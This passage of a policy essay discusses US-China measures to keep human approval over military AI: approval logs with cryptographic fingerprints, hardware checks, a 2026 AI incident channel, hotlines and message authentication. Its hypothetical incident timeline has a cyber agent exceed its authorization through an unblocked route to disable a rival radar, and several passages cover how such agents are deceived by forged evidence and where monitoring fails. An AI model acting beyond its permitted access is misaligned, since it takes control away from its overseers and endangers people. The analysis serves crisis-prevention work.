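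Kahl suggests that the two militaries exchange testing principles and describe their procedures without sharing code. Perry World House points out that commercial AI companies' testing standards are already partly public, so governments could refer to them without revealing secret programmes. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be a start, but even a good chatbot test provides little evidence of how a missile battery would handle a false radar track.

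Kahl also proposes advance notice of exercises involving drone swarms and other autonomous systems, followed by a summary of the safety lessons. Sun Chenghao would add deployment notices and post-operation reports. The United States and China could extend the voluntary arrangement they have had since 2014 for notifying each other of major military activities.

Approval records would come closest to showing that a state keeps the limit. A state could make its records checkable without revealing its operations by using a cryptographic fingerprint, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Each day, the military would send its rival the fingerprint of that day's approval log. The rival could not work out the log's contents from the fingerprint, but if anyone later changed even one letter of the log, the fingerprint would no longer match. After an incident, the state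 could show its rival the relevant log and prove that nobody had changed it since the fingerprint was sent. It could not prove that the log was complete, because a cheating state might leave out strikes that no human had approved.

The most ambitious proposals build the check into computing hardware. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks about monitoring the development of advanced AI describes hardware that could use cryptography to verify how it has been used without revealing a secret training process. The article warns that each extra assurance may expose something else. The method would be harder to apply to weapons, because a chip in a launcher might correctly report that it runs software requiring an officer's key while a second computer has its own connection to the trigger. Inspecting the AI model would not settle the matter either. Fujimoto and Benz say that methods for reading a model's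 internal workings are not yet mature enough to provide evidence that all experts would accept.

A rival can also learn about the limit by watching how the AI agents behave. If another state's AI-enabled drones met the rival's aircraft 300 times without firing an unauthorized shot, the rival could be 95% confident that such shots occur in fewer than about 1% of encounters, provided the encounters were alike and independent. But this evidence would come from calm periods, and the drones' owner could change their permissions before a crisis.

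### When approval makes a mistake look deliberate

One drawback of a widely trusted limit is that when a state is known to require human approval for every strike, its victims have less reason to think that any particular strike was a mistake.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that during a crisis there is a 1% chance that a rival attacks a radar deliberately and a 1% chance that it does so by mistake, because of deception or malfunction. If the radar is attacked, the victim should think the two explanations equally likely. If human approval cuts the chance of a mistaken attack to 0.1%, attacks become rarer, but the chance that an attack was deliberate rises to 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 91%.

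The victim's reaction determines whether this cancels the benefit. If its chance of retaliating equals its belief that the attack was deliberate, the limit is still clearly worthwhile, because the risk of a war by mistake falls from 1% × 0.5 = 0.5% to 0.1% × 0.91 ≈ 0.09%. But if the victim retaliates only when it is at least 70% sure, it would never retaliate without the limit and always retaliate with it, so the limit would raise the risk of a mistaken war from zero to 0.1%. Uncertainty is still not a good policy, because if the victim never retaliated, a rival could attack deliberately whenever it liked and blame its software.

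The two sides therefore need a credible way to say "this was not ordered". A denial alone is not very convincing, since a deliberate attacker would issue one too. It is more convincing when it comes with steps a real attacker would not want to take, such as shutting down the agent, pulling back nearby aircraft and handing over evidence. If a person approved the strike on forged evidence, the government has to make the more embarrassing admission that it ordered the attack because someone fooled it. Denying the order would be a lie, which the approval log might later expose.

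India and Pakistan have already faced a version of this problem. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which landed more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan. It carried no warhead, killed nobody and came in a quiet month. Pakistan announced the intrusion the next day, and India admitted the accident a day later. Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately and asked for a joint investigation, which did not happen. India dismissed three air force officers that August. Pakistan did not retaliate, but restraint would be harder in the more dangerous circumstances that someone plotting to start a war would choose.

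### The incident channel of September 2026

The United States and China have agreed to build a channel on which they could report such an incident. Newsday's *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026) reports that just before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that September, Bessent said the United States was proposing a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents after the visit. China confirmed the channel, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also reports a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November.

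Both governments also said they would speed up work on military crisis communications. China's foreign ministry added that the two sides had agreed to sign a memorandum on strengthening crisis communications and preventing crises between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The one-page Chinese statement contained few details.

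CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". But China's statement kept "artificial intelligence". The ambiguity that affects the Shenzhen understanding could therefore also affect which incidents each side reports.

The governments appear to have built little since then. On 10 November, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), Bessent still described the direct channel as something the two sides expected to establish. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what would happen after an alert. It cites Christopher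 LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could misread a technical event as an attack. By early December, there was no public report that the November round had taken place or that the militaries had signed the memorandum.

It is also unclear whether the channel would carry news of a military accident. Bessent spoke of serious incidents involving each nation's models, which may not include an agent inside a weapon. China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue took place within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). If officials from those talks run the channel, an alert about a disabled radar might take too long to reach the commander deciding how to respond. Lawfare's practical solution is to cover both civilian and military AI on one hotline or agree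 explicitly to discuss AI incidents on the existing ones.

### Calls that nobody answered

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Soviet diplomats in Washington were still sending messages home by telegraph runner. After the crisis, in 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the first superpower hotline. For the United States and China, War on the Rocks lists a maritime safety agreement in January 1998, a secure telephone link between the presidents that April and a defence telephone link in February 2008.

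Having a crisis hotline has not guaranteed that the other side will answer. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, American officials struggled for hours to reach anyone senior in Beijing. In February 2023, China did not take a crisis-line call from the Pentagon after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country. China had also suspended several military talks with the United States in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2023.

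One common explanation is that Beijing sees hotlines as a safety net that encourages risky American patrols near its coast. Another is that Chinese officers cannot say much until party leaders have decided on a position. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK China* (2024) includes a more hopeful view from an interviewee named Zhao, who says China typically favours private, direct communication when it is worried about escalation. If so, the silence in 2023 may have meant Beijing was angry but not afraid of a war. But the caller cannot know that, and after a strike on a radar would see silence as a sign of guilt.

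Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings with a narrow scope, modelled partly on the 1998 maritime agreement. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* similarly recommends that officials keep the channel working through routine exchanges, so that they are not using it for the first time when it matters most. Under its proposal, the channel would be voluntary and carry no enforceable commitments, which makes agreement easier but does not solve the problem of unanswered calls. A modest addition would be a promise that a duty officer will acknowledge every message within ten minutes, even if the officer may say only "received, we are checking". Party leaders could approve that sentence in advance.

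### One incident, from alert to pause

Suppose a third party forges evidence that state B is preparing an attack on state A. A's cyber agent needs approval to act outside its own network, but finds a route its owner forgot to block and disables one of B's coastal radars.

| Time | What happens | What the plotter could forge |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | B's radar fails, and engineers trace the commands to A | |
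| 02:16 | B raises its alert level and calls A | A message from B saying that its missiles are already in the air |
| 02:19 | A's duty officer says that A is checking | A call from A saying that the radar was a warning |
| 02:31 | A finds no approval in its log and shuts the agent down | |
| 02:36 | A says that nobody ordered the attack and that its aircraft are turning back | A second message from A withdrawing the first |
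| 02:50 | B sees the aircraft turn back and says it will hold fire | A refusal from B |
| 03:05 | Both sides agree to a 24-hour pause | |

The forged call at 02:19 is probably the most dangerous. B already has real evidence of an attack from A's network, so it is inclined to believe a familiar voice admitting to the attack. If the plotter has also attacked A, as in a double-sided false flag, each side will expect the other to lie.

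A digital signature would stop these forgeries. Officials would exchange public keys in person before any crisis, and each side would keep its matching private key secret. A's computer would sign each message with its private key, and B's computer would check the signature with A's public key. The check would fail if the plotter changed a word or wrote a new message without the private key. Each message would also need a time and a serial number, or the plotter could record a genuine threat from an old exercise and resend it.

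Voice calls need a separate check, since AI can imitate a defence minister's voice. The officer receiving the call could hang up and dial a number agreed in advance, or ask the caller for a code from a sealed list. A callback would probably have exposed the man who impersonated India's foreign minister in 2008. Kahl proposes that the United States and China agree on ways to verify text and voice messages, and promise never to fake each other's official communications with AI. For preventing catalytic war, verification matters more than the promise, because the promise does not bind a third party.

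Authentication proves who sent a message, but not that it is true. A signed denial from A might still be a lie, so B waits to see the aircraft turn back. The plotter might also steal a key or cut the line. The two sides would need a backup channel and an understanding that a dead line is not itself a sign of attack.

Sun wants crisis channels to include technical ways of telling a genuine failure from a hostile act. That would be very useful at 02:36, but A would not want to hand over the agent's full records, because they show how it breaks into networks. A could more easily share the forged evidence that deceived the agent, which would reveal fewer secrets and might help both governments find the third party.

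### The case for keeping an unverifiable limit

Sceptics argue that unverifiable promises favour whichever side cheats. In the delegation game, a state did worst when it kept human approval while its rival delegated. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) reports the broader objection that AI will be exceptionally hard to control because it is a general-purpose technology with civilian origins. CNAS itself thinks a ban on all military uses of AI is probably infeasible.

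The objection is strong against agreements that require a state to give up something valuable. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the US-China talks to work towards agreements that would constrain China's AI development and modestly limit American capabilities. Neither side could sensibly accept such constraints without a way to detect cheating.

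A state may gain by requiring human approval for first strikes even if its rival cheats. A state that starts a strike chooses the moment, so saving a few minutes usually matters little. In the delegation game, cutting the speed advantage from 3 to 1 made human approval the better choice whatever the rival did. A state that secretly broke its promise would then be worse off, because it would be easier to trick into a war.

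Outsiders also have some reason to believe a promise they can't inspect. AI Frontiers argues that authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to hand important decisions to anyone or anything else. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* says that even the United States and China share an interest in avoiding inadvertent war, and cites the Lima statement as evidence. Both points are more convincing for nuclear weapons than for cyber operations, because leaders delegate cyber operations more readily and officers may think a few minutes matter in them.

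The argument for requiring human approval even if rivals do not fails when speed is valuable enough, for example when a government believes that its missiles will be destroyed unless it fires first. The government then has the strongest reason to break any promise to keep human approval, and neither inspection nor a hotline is likely to stop it.

A state that keeps human approval while its rival delegates to an agent is also exposed to the rival's mistakes. In the version of the game with a speed advantage of 1, that state loses 3, and 2 of that comes from the risk that the rival's agent will start a false war. It therefore has a selfish reason to help the rival avoid being deceived. If American intelligence learned that a third party was forging evidence to fool a Chinese agent, warning Beijing would protect the United States too.
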